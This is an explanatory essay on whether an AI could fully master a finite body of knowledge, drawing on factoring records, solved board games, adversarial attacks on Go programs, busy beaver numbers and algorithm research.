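# Is there a finite body of knowledge that an AI system could fully master?

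## What it would mean for knowledge to be finite

The question is whether there is a body of knowledge, small enough to write down, that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could master so fully that it would have little left to learn. The answer matters for forecasts of superhuman general competence, meaning performance above that of human experts across nearly all the tasks people care about. If the knowledge behind those tasks would fit on a few shelves of books, complete mastery may be close. Otherwise, a system could far outperform any person and still not know most of what there is to find out.

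The case for a finite body of knowledge rests on how short the fundamentals of some fields are. The usual axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of ordinary mathematics, fit on about one page. Physicists need only a few equations to describe matter under everyday conditions, and chemistry rests on the same equations. The definition of a small programming language fills a thin book. A student who understands a derivation does not have to memorise its result. So a system that had the fundamentals of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming, and could reason from them without error or fatigue, would seem to already have the rest, because it could work out answers that a person would look up.

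We can easily grant that the fundamentals are short. But the argument also depends on two assumptions that are open to doubt: that the other truths in these fields follow from the fundamentals, and that a reasoner who has the fundamentals can reach those truths in practice.

The novelist Ian McEwan asked a more careful version of the question in *The Last Question* (Edge, 2018), for which an online forum of scientists and writers asked its contributors for a final question. He asked what proportion of "all significant knowledge", supposing the sum to be finite, humans could eventually attain with the aid of intelligent machines. The word "significant" matters because the sum of all knowledge is plainly infinite, since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 + 1 = 3 and so on already make an endless list of things to know. The sum of significant knowledge may be finite, but only relative to somebody's choice of what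 counts.

The mathematician John D. Cook is wary of choices like this. He writes that the way to know it all is to change the definition of "all", as schools do when they make it mean everything on the test. As a young child, he thought he would know everything if he read every volume of the World Book Encyclopedia, but he would have known only what its editors chose to include. He accepts that a smaller world can help a person concentrate for a while, but he worries that people who master it will forget that they drew the boundary themselves. Another contributor to Edge asked why humans behave as though what they can know is finite, and Cook's remark about schools at least partly answers that. Whether significant knowledge would run out under a fair boundary is a harder question, and it depends on whether all truths follow from a small base.

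### Kinds of knowledge, senses of "finite", grades of mastery

People use the word "knowledge" for at least four things. Rules are the basic statements of a field from which much else follows, such as axioms, physical laws, the definition of a programming language, or the rules of a game. Consequences are what follows from the rules, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Particular facts are truths about the world that the rules alone don't determine, so someone has to observe or record them, such as where a river runs. Skills and methods are ways of getting something done, and a person can memorize every relevant statement and still lack them. Cook gives the example of a learner of English who tries to learn all the vocabulary first and so never speaks.

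Most real competence mixes these kinds of knowledge. Cook doubts that anyone could exhaustively understand even C, a small programming language, including the subtleties of how its features work on different machines. C is defined by a set of rules, but how a given machine carries them out is partly a particular fact about that machine. Particular facts cannot all be reduced to consequences of rules. The course of a river may follow from physical law and the earlier state of the Earth, but that earlier state is itself a particular fact, and nobody has a full record of it.

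"Finite" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the knowledge has a finite description, as the rules for multiplying whole numbers do. It can mean that there are finitely many truths, which is false of multiplication because there is no largest number. Or it can mean that the knowledge is small enough to hold and use. A multiplication table for all 135-digit numbers is finite but too large for that, since it would have about $4 \times 10^{269}$ entries and the observable universe has only around $10^{80}$ atoms. Cook advises that it is often practical to think of finite things as infinite, which is sound advice here.

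Mastery has levels. The lowest is reciting a field's rules. Full mastery is far above that, and means being able to derive the right answer to every question in the field on request. Doing better than people is a much weaker achievement. One of the questions sent to Edge was how to design a machine that could correctly answer every question, including that one. A further level is knowing which answers are worth having. A reader replying to Cook wrote that the stock of things to learn may be infinite, but that a person who can judge what matters faces a much more manageable set.

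### An example: multiplying and factoring

Children learn the rules for multiplying whole numbers in primary school, and those rules determine the product of any two whole numbers, however long. They also determine which numbers multiply together to make a given one. For example, 15 is 3 times 5. Both 3 and 5 are primes, which are whole numbers above 1 that can be divided only by 1 and themselves. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, and finding them requires no observation of the world because they follow from the rules.

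Even so, nobody can see the factors of a large number just by knowing the rules. The obvious procedure is to try dividing by each prime up to the number's square root. For a 270-digit number with two prime factors of 135 digits each, this takes roughly $2 \times 10^{132}$ divisions. A machine doing a billion billion divisions per second would need more than $10^{106}$ years.

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman put this difficulty to use in 1977. In their encryption scheme, RSA, anyone may know a certain large number, but only someone who has its two prime factors can read the messages. In 1991 their company published a list of such numbers and challenged the public to factor them. *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) explains that the answers are easy to verify, because anyone who has one of the primes can divide the number by it.

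The figures for the recent records below come from *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks them. A bit is one binary digit. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year. The two units are not directly comparable because a graphics processor is much more powerful than a processor core.

| Number | Length | Date | Who factored it | Computing used |
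|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-240 | 795 bits | December 2019 | French and American team | about 900 core-years |
| RSA-250 | 829 bits | February 2020 | the same team | about 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 862 bits | September 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition | about 13.5 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 896 bits | September 2026 | Stephen Weis of Anthropic | about 30 GPU-years |

The names of RSA numbers are confusing because some count decimal digits and others count bits, as Cook points out in *New RSA number factored*. RSA-896 has 896 bits, or 270 decimal digits. Weis (2026) printed its two factors in *RSA-896*, and a reader can begin to check them by hand. They end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. The record still stood on 1 December 2026, although Lu had factored the challenge number RSA-270 in November, because RSA-270 has only 895 bits.

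All of these people used the number field sieve rather than trial division. The sieve develops an old trick with squares. For example, 91 equals $10^2 - 3^2$, which is $(10 - 3)(10 + 3)$, or 7 × 13. Nobody can spot a suitable pair of squares for a 270-digit number, so the sieve collects a huge stock of "relations", equations between numbers that break up into fairly small primes. Linear algebra then picks out a set of relations that multiply together to give a square on each side. The two squares differ by a multiple of the target number, and a short calculation then has a good chance of giving a factor. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu collected 13.85 billion relations for RSA-260, 8.3 billion of them distinct, and that the linear algebra involved a matrix with about 656 million rows.

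The sieve belongs with skills and methods. A person could know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and never think of the sieve, and knowing the algorithm isn't enough to run it well. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, told Hall to expect RSA-260 to need about three times as much computing as RSA-250. Lu kept the algorithm and improved the engineering. With the help of Devin, his company's AI coding agent, he moved the heavy work to graphics processors, which by his own estimate made the sieving about ten times cheaper than the best previous public practice. Weis did much the same with Anthropic's model Claude. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026) reports that Weis stressed he had not significantly sped up the algorithm itself. A record that had stood for six years was broken twice in 16 days, entirely through better know-how.

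Mathematicians were also still finding general theorems about factoring that autumn. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time $N^{o(1)}$*, proved that a procedure with no random choices can find the smallest prime factor of any number $N$ in $N^{o(1)}$ steps, which eventually grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of $N$. The best earlier guarantee was roughly the fifth root of $N$. The result takes 13 lines to state in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and about 35,000 lines to prove. In November Google published a paper in which its AI system Cogentic presents a proof of a faster guarantee for procedures that may use random choices. The previous best dated from 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reported that Google had yet to release the files for checking the proof by computer, and that the paper does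 not show a practical way to break RSA encryption. Rousseau's theorem, and Cogentic's if its proof holds, follow from axioms that mathematicians had already accepted for about a century.

A more worrying example came from cryptography in December. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the discovery valid and says it concerns algorithms in current use. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether factoring is involved. Specialists had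 tried for years to break the cryptography in common use and had missed these weaknesses, though they followed from its mathematics.

Multiplication is thus finite in its rules, which a child can learn, but not in the truths that follow from them. No one has shown full mastery of even the questions about factors. RSA-2048, a challenge number of the length that much current encryption relies on, has no publicly known factors. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring it would take about 35 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-896, though this figure is extrapolated from the sieve's theoretical running time and is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. The rules of multiplication also give no hint of which answers are worth having. Hardly anyone wants the factors of a random 270-digit number, but people want those of the RSA numbers because factoring records show how long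 an encryption key has to be, a use that Nadia Heninger, another member of the 2020 team, described in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020).

A defender of the finite-knowledge claim can reply that factoring a number takes more computing but no more learning, since the factors were already implicit in the number. That is right if learning means taking in information that one's existing knowledge does not already imply. But by that definition, a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture from the standard axioms has learned nothing either. Forecasts about AI concern what a system will be able to do, so the useful definition for them is the everyday one, in which learning something means becoming able to give an answer one could not give before.

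### Why short rules can leave so much over

One reason is combinatorial explosion, the very fast growth in the number of possible arrangements as one adds parts. Ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and 300 switches have about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy. A pack of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, but anyone can sort one in a few minutes because sorting does not require checking every order. Combinatorial explosion makes a problem too hard to solve only when no such shortcut exists or nobody has found one.

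The other is emergence, the regular behaviour of a large system that people describe with concepts absent from the rules for its parts. Suppose the only rule governs how each driver adjusts speed to the car in front. The rule doesn't mention traffic jams, yet on a crowded road jams form and drift backwards while every car moves forwards. A simulation with only this rule will produce jams, so they follow from it. But someone who had mastered the rule would still have to notice the jams and decide that they are worth naming. Philosophers dispute whether all emergent behaviour follows from the rules for the parts in this way.

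The claim that knowledge is finite is better tested in fields where people know the rules well enough to see what remains unknown. In medicine and economics, experts may be unable to answer a question because nobody has found the rules yet. People invented the rules of board games, so they know them completely, and researchers have solved a few of the games. Programming languages are also human inventions with exact definitions. Mathematicians choose their axioms, though Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent and usable list of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. People are still discovering the rules of physics and chemistry, but the laws for ordinary matter are secure enough that most open questions about it are not about the laws themselves. Much of the written record consists of particular facts that cannot be derived from rules, so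 the test there is how much of it a system has stored.

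## Board games: complete rules and incomplete mastery

Chess, Go and draughts each have a finite number of positions, and any question about a position can be answered without observing the world. The rules therefore determine the result from any position if both sides play perfectly, and a computer with unlimited time and memory could find it. If knowing a short set of rules is ever enough for complete mastery, it should be enough in these games.

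### Solving checkers

Checkers, the form of draughts popular in North America, has about $5 \times 10^{20}$ possible positions. Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta and his colleagues began working on it in 1989, and in 2007 they announced a proof that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Their program Chinook was already much stronger than any human player by 1996, eleven years before the proof.

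The team that solved checkers worked from both ends of the game. A position with a single piece on the board is a trivial win for the side that has it. Perfect play from a two-piece position either leads to a one-piece position, whose value is already known, or repeats itself, which makes a draw. The team continued this way up to ten pieces, which gave them a database of the correct results for 39 trillion positions, compressed into 237 gigabytes. They also ran a search from the opening position, following lines of play until they reached the database. The rule that a player who can capture must do so helped a great deal, because it means that pieces leave the board quickly.

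The forward search covered about $10^{14}$ positions. Even with the database added, that is fewer than one in a million of the positions in the game. The rest were unnecessary because a proof that Black can at least draw must cover every move White might make, but only one reply by Black to each. Suppose there are always eight legal moves and a game lasts ten turns, five for each side. Then there are $8^{10}$ possible games, or about a billion, but a complete strategy for Black has to cover only $8^5 = 32{,}768$ of them. A drawing strategy for Black and another for White together prove that the game is a draw.

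The same saving appears in the opening moves of the checkers proof. Black has seven possible first moves. For one of them, the team showed that none of White's seven replies wins, so Black can at least draw. For each of the other six, they needed to find only one White reply that stops Black from winning.

A game can be "solved" in several senses. In Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board with stones. A draw is impossible, and an extra stone never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then use that strategy too, but both players can't win. The first player therefore wins with perfect play. This proof doesn't provide a strategy, and nobody knows one for large boards, so Hex on those boards is called ultra-weakly solved. Checkers is weakly solved, since researchers know both the result of perfect play and a strategy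 that achieves it from the starting position. A game is strongly solved when someone has worked out the value of every position, as researchers have for Awari, which has about $10^{12}$ positions.

Only a strong solution amounts to full mastery, and checkers doesn't have one. A program that uses the checkers proof will never lose, but it may miss a win if the opponent blunders. Othello, which has about $10^{28}$ positions, also lacks a strong solution. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, proved by computer that perfect play ends in a draw, and provided software that can always get at least a draw from the start.

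### Chess endgames and the limits of tables

Chess has an estimated $10^{40}$ to $10^{50}$ positions, and the game as a whole remains unsolved. But for positions with few pieces, programmers have built endgame tables, which give the exact result of every position they cover.

To build a table, a program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, marks the checkmates, and works backwards from them. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that the opponent loses, and lost if every move leads to a position that the opponent wins. The program repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. Captures lead to tables with one piece fewer and promotions to tables with one pawn fewer, so the program must build those tables first.

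Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. They cover about $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ positions, according to *Op1*, an announcement by the free chess site Lichess. Eight-piece positions number about $3.8 \times 10^{16}$, some 90 times as many. Lichess now offers tables for 1.3% of these, generated by Marc Bourzutschky. The tables take up 63 TiB, or about 69 trillion bytes, and cover positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other on the same file. Neither of these pawns can promote until there is a capture, so Bourzutschky could leave out most of the other eight-piece tables. Such pairs often survive from the starting position, so this 1.3% includes about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach.

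One of those endings comes from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Black had only one move that held the draw, a bishop retreat to the corner. Analysts took about thirty years to establish this conclusively, although any beginner's book contained every rule they needed. A user can now look up the answer instantly.

Lichess doesn't expect full eight-piece tables any time soon. In *Tablebase suggestion*, on the TalkChess forum, syzygy (2026) reported in May that their new program for generating them was quite far along, but left open whether anyone would use it to make the complete set.

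A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and multiplying by 90 for each of the 24 pieces after the eighth would give more than $10^{63}$ positions. This overestimates the total because the board fills up and each side has a fixed set of pieces. But even the lowest estimate for the whole game, $10^{40}$, is too many positions to tabulate. The Lichess tables use roughly one bit per position. If each bit could be stored in a single atom, tables for $10^{40}$ positions would need a cube of silicon nearly six kilometres on each side, and tables for $10^{50}$ would need almost twice the volume of the Earth. A machine that processed a billion billion positions per second would take about $3 \times 10^{14}$ years to process the smaller set, more than 20,000 times the age of the universe.

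This arithmetic rules out a strong solution by tables, but not a proof like the one for checkers. Nobody knows how long the shortest such proof for chess would be, and the number of positions is a poor guide to its length. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) gives drawing strategies for both sides of a chess game on a 5 × 5 board. That game is about as complex as checkers, whose proof took computers years of work, yet a person can check the whole minichess proof by hand.

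### Superhuman play without a solution

A program can play a game far better than any human without having solved it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) given only the rules.

AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability $p$ for each move and a forecast $v$ of the result, where $-1$ is a loss and $+1$ a win. The network's parameters $\theta$ start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. The program then plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, mostly along moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet tried often. This search yields a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, which are usually better than $p$.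 When the game ends, the rules supply the actual result, $z$. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term measures the error in the forecast, the second is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those from the search, and the third discourages large parameters. Improving the network improves the search, which then gives the network better targets.

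AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time, after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games it learned from. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew 72. In a later test of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six, according to Scientific American. Most experts believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, in which case a perfect player would have lost none of these games.

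Chess programs are still improving. According to the Stockfish project, version 18 is up to 46 Elo points stronger than version 17, and a 46-point advantage implies an expected score of about 57%. Version 17 was already far stronger than any human. The gap between the best human play and the best possible play is therefore larger than version 17's lead over the best humans, but nobody can tell how much larger unless chess is solved.

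### Amateurs' tricks against superhuman Go programs

Experiments with Go show that a superhuman program can make crude errors, not only the rare and subtle ones that the six losses could suggest. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group with no empty point next to it comes off the board. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did.

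Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This adversary could query KataGo's network during its training, which took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until a move or so before the capture. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs.

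People can use the trick too. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from ring positions. This worked against the original adversary, but the adversary began winning again after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested KataGo's improved networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other was a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, and played at roughly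 the level of top human players. "Visits" in the table measure how much the defending program searches before each move.

| Defending program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| the same network | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
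| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, more again | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows do not rank the defences fairly, because each adversary was trained differently. More search helps. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the follow-up work, reports that the adversary's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make attacks impractical to find. But none of the defences tested held up against a newly trained adversary.

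A KataGo developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, attributed the weakness to combinatorial explosion and a lack of practice. A ring can be large or small, race to capture a neighbouring group, or contain another ring, and these and other features can combine in a vast number of ways. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well enough. So KataGo has the capture rule exactly right but still misjudges positions that many humans find simple.

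KataGo's main training run switched in August 2026 to transformer networks, which are stronger than all the earlier ones. There appears to be no published test of the ring attack on them, so it is unclear how KataGo would do against it today. The result for the vision transformer suggests that the change of design won't be enough by itself to stop the attack, though that program was weaker and its training was much shorter.

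In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, did better than expected against KataGo by more ordinary means, winning a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favor (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* puts the value of that handicap at about 18 points. Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Three games are a small sample, and Shin would not claim that he could win such matches consistently. He also remarked that KataGo takes no desperate risks when it is behind, so its results in handicap games may understate its strength. In International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he calls it impossible at present to beat AI in an even game. By comparison, a much weaker player who knew about rings had been able to give an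 earlier KataGo a nine-stone handicap and still win.

### What survives a change of rules

Even exact knowledge of a game applies to only one set of rules. In chess, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. In the Syzygy endgame table for four knights against a queen, the result depends on this rule in about 7.4 million of 20.3 billion positions. If the rule changed, the table would be wrong for those positions until someone corrected it.

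AlphaZero's method transfers easily between games, but what it learns does not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Those games are very different, but *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) examined nine small changes to chess, such as a ban on castling. The researchers retrained AlphaZero from scratch for each change and found that the relative values of the pieces shifted. In self-play at a minute per move, White scored 50.8% in ordinary chess and 54.0% when pawns could advance two squares from anywhere. Because they retrained each time, the study doesn't show how badly the original network would have played under the new rules.

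Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) report a more direct test in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. Their network's ability to play legal moves carried over to strange positions far better than its ability to choose good ones. They trained it on about 525 million ordinary positions, each labelled with Stockfish's top move, and had it play without search. They did not give it the rules, but all its moves in ordinary positions were legal. When they shuffled the back-row pieces in the starting position, about 96% of its moves were still legal. It chose Stockfish's top move 23% of the time, compared with 56% in ordinary positions. That comparison exaggerates the decline, because a starting position offers many good moves, and 89% of the network's choices were among Stockfish's top ten. On bizarre boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90% of its moves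 were legal but only 14% were in the top ten.

An obvious remedy is to train on many rule sets at once, as KataGo does. A single network handles many board sizes and several versions of the rules, and one of its inputs marks moves that would illegally repeat an earlier position. Even so, Tseng and colleagues found an adversary that beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games, at 512 visits, by exploiting the ban on repetition. KataGo gives away two stones in a line of play that relies on capturing one back, and the ban blocks the recapture. The KataGo developer found that the network's predictions in these positions were the same under every version of the rule. The version makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, so self-play had provided very little training signal about when it matters.

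## Programming: a small language and unpredictable programs

A board game has a fixed number of positions, so a large enough table could hold the answer to every question about it. Programs have no such limit, even in a language simpler than the rules of chess. Suppose a machine has a few counters, each holding a whole number of any size, and only two instructions. One adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1 from a counter or, if the counter is at zero, jumps to a given line of the program. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that these two instructions are enough to express any computation a computer can perform.

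Alan Turing had described a different minimal machine in 1936. In its simplest form, a Turing machine has an endless tape of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a short table specifies either that the machine halts or which symbol it writes, which direction it moves and which state comes next. Modern languages are more convenient and modern hardware is much faster, but they can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't.

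### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts upwards until it finds a multiple of 7 soon stops, but one that looks for an odd number divisible by 2 runs forever. Turing's work led to a proof that no program can tell in every case whether a given program will stop. The question is therefore called undecidable.

Suppose someone had written such a program, H. It takes the text of any program P and any input, and always answers correctly, yes or no, whether P stops on that input. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it uses H to find out whether P stops when given P's own text as input. D then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

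When D runs on its own text, it either stops, which means H wrongly answered no, or runs forever, which means H wrongly answered yes. So H cannot exist. The proof makes no assumption about how H works, so it applies to any AI system that runs on a computer.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to programs' input-output behaviour, as opposed to their text or speed. Rice's theorem states that if some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can decide in every case whether a given program has it. Doubling the input is one such property. To find out whether some program P halts, one could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then doubles whatever number the user entered. The new program doubles numbers only if P halts, so a perfect test for doubling would solve the halting problem.

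These theorems rule out full mastery of questions about programs, for people and machines alike, but they don't make any particular program impossible to analyse. A method can settle many cases if it is allowed to answer "don't know" in the rest, and programmers can stick to programs that are easy to analyse, such as those in which every loop runs a fixed number of times. A real computer also has finite memory, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself. That makes its halting problem decidable in principle, but combinatorial explosion usually leaves far too many states to run through.

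### Busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a sequence of numbers. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that an n-state Turing machine with two symbols can take before halting, if it starts on a tape full of zeros.

| States | Possible machines | BB(n) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 | Radó, 1962 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 4.8 million | 21 | Lin and Radó, 1965 |
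| 4 | 7 billion | 107 | Brady, 1983 |
| 5 | 17 trillion | 47,176,870 | bbchallenge, 2024 |
| 6 | $6 \times 10^{16}$ | unknown | none |

No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, anybody could test whether an n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no other halting five-state machine runs longer took until 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof by bbchallenge, an online collaboration in which most contributors had no academic post. By skipping machines that differ only trivially from others, the contributors reduced 17 trillion candidates to 181,385,789. They then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle whether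 the machines in a large family halt. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one, includes no halting one, and has no step leading out of it. A machine with such a set can never halt.

The deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines enters a repeating loop only after more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines of Coq, the proof assistant that checked the whole argument. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), contributors finished translating the full proof into Lean in July, after Claude had translated the proofs for all but two of the machines.

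Experts had been too pessimistic about these problems. Radó thought in 1963 that the four-state case was hopeless, and Allen Brady, who solved it, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state value. The six-state case is harder for a more specific reason. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* describes a machine called Antihydra whose behaviour comes down to a problem in number theory. The problem concerns a sequence that starts at 8, in which each number is the previous one multiplied by 3/2 and rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. Antihydra halts only if, at some point, the sequence has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. If odd and even numbers occurred as randomly as heads and tails, this would almost certainly never happen, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

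On 30 October 2026, 608 six-state machines remained undecided, counting equivalent machines once. There had been 964 in early September, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* for that month attributes much of the faster progress to the growing use of AI solvers. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than a tower of powers, 10 to the 10 to the 10 and so on. The number of tens in that tower is itself a tower of tens, whose height is a third tower of about eight tens. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson describes the function as leaping from the millions to beyond observable reality between five states and six.

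Knowing a busy beaver number could settle a famous conjecture. Christian Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and it was still open when Blanchard and colleagues wrote. A program can check 4, 6, 8 and so on, halting only if it finds a counterexample, and programmers have built such a machine with 25 states. Anyone who knew BB(25) could in principle run the machine for that many steps. If it had not halted by then, the conjecture would be true. In practice, BB(25) is far too large for this, and establishing its value would require first finding out whether the Goldbach machine halts.

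The same applies to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how primes are distributed. In September 2026 Joseph Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts only if the hypothesis is false. Two months later Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis with Claude's help, and Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. So the machine never halts, which nobody could have established by running it, however long it ran. For some machines with a few hundred states, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot settle whether they halt.

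### Computational irreducibility

Even when a program is certain to halt, there may be no faster way to learn its result than to run it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that all update at once by a fixed rule. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. A cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 only if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0.

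| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 000010000 |
| 1 | 000101000 | 000111000 |
| 2 | 001000100 | 001100100 |
| 3 | 010101010 | 011011110 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut for finding any cell without running the automaton. If every second cell at step $n$ is numbered from the left edge of the pattern, starting from $k = 0$, then cell $k$ is 1 exactly when every 1 in the binary form of $k$ lines up with a 1 in the binary form of $n$. The cells in between are all 0. Finding a cell at step one trillion requires comparing only two 40-digit binary numbers, whereas running the automaton would take about $10^{24}$ updates. Rule 30 looks no more complicated, but the middle of its pattern appears random, and Wolfram found no comparable shortcut. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether the central column has one.

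Mathematicians have proved that irreducible computations exist. The time hierarchy theorem, from 1965, shows that some problems solvable in a given number of steps cannot be solved in substantially fewer by any program. Matthew Cook proved that another automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation, so some questions about its long-run behaviour are undecidable. Wolfram went further and conjectured that irreducibility is common in nature, occurring in almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not predict, accepts that irreducibility in any given natural system is an empirical expectation, not a theorem. (Chaos, the growth of small measurement errors, is a separate obstacle to prediction.) The essay also points out that no general procedure can tell whether a process has a shortcut, so people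 usually find out by looking for one. Failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists, as computer scientists learned in October 2026.

### A surprise in the basic theory of algorithms

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of $n$ numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm sorts the list and then, for each number, scans the rest for a pair that cancels it, which takes about $n^2$ steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of $n$ points. Familiar methods solve it in about $n^3$ steps.

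Decades of work had reduced these running times only slightly, without lowering either exponent, so many researchers adopted the hypothesis that no algorithm could lower the exponents. They used it to explain why progress on other problems had also stalled. Their explanations relied on reductions, which are procedures for turning one problem into another. If a fast algorithm for problem B would also give a fast one for 3SUM, then B is probably hard.

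Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted both hypotheses with algorithms that take on the order of $n^{1.9992}$ and $n^{2.9995}$ steps. Claude discovered the main algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened, and Claude also checked the main results in Lean. The algorithm multiplies two large tables of numbers, one tall and narrow and the other short and wide, when only a small share of the entries in the product matter. It takes fewer steps than there are entries in the full product. Researchers already knew how to reduce both 3SUM and shortest paths to this task, and had used those reductions to argue that the task was hard. Combined with the new algorithm, the same reductions give faster algorithms for both problems.

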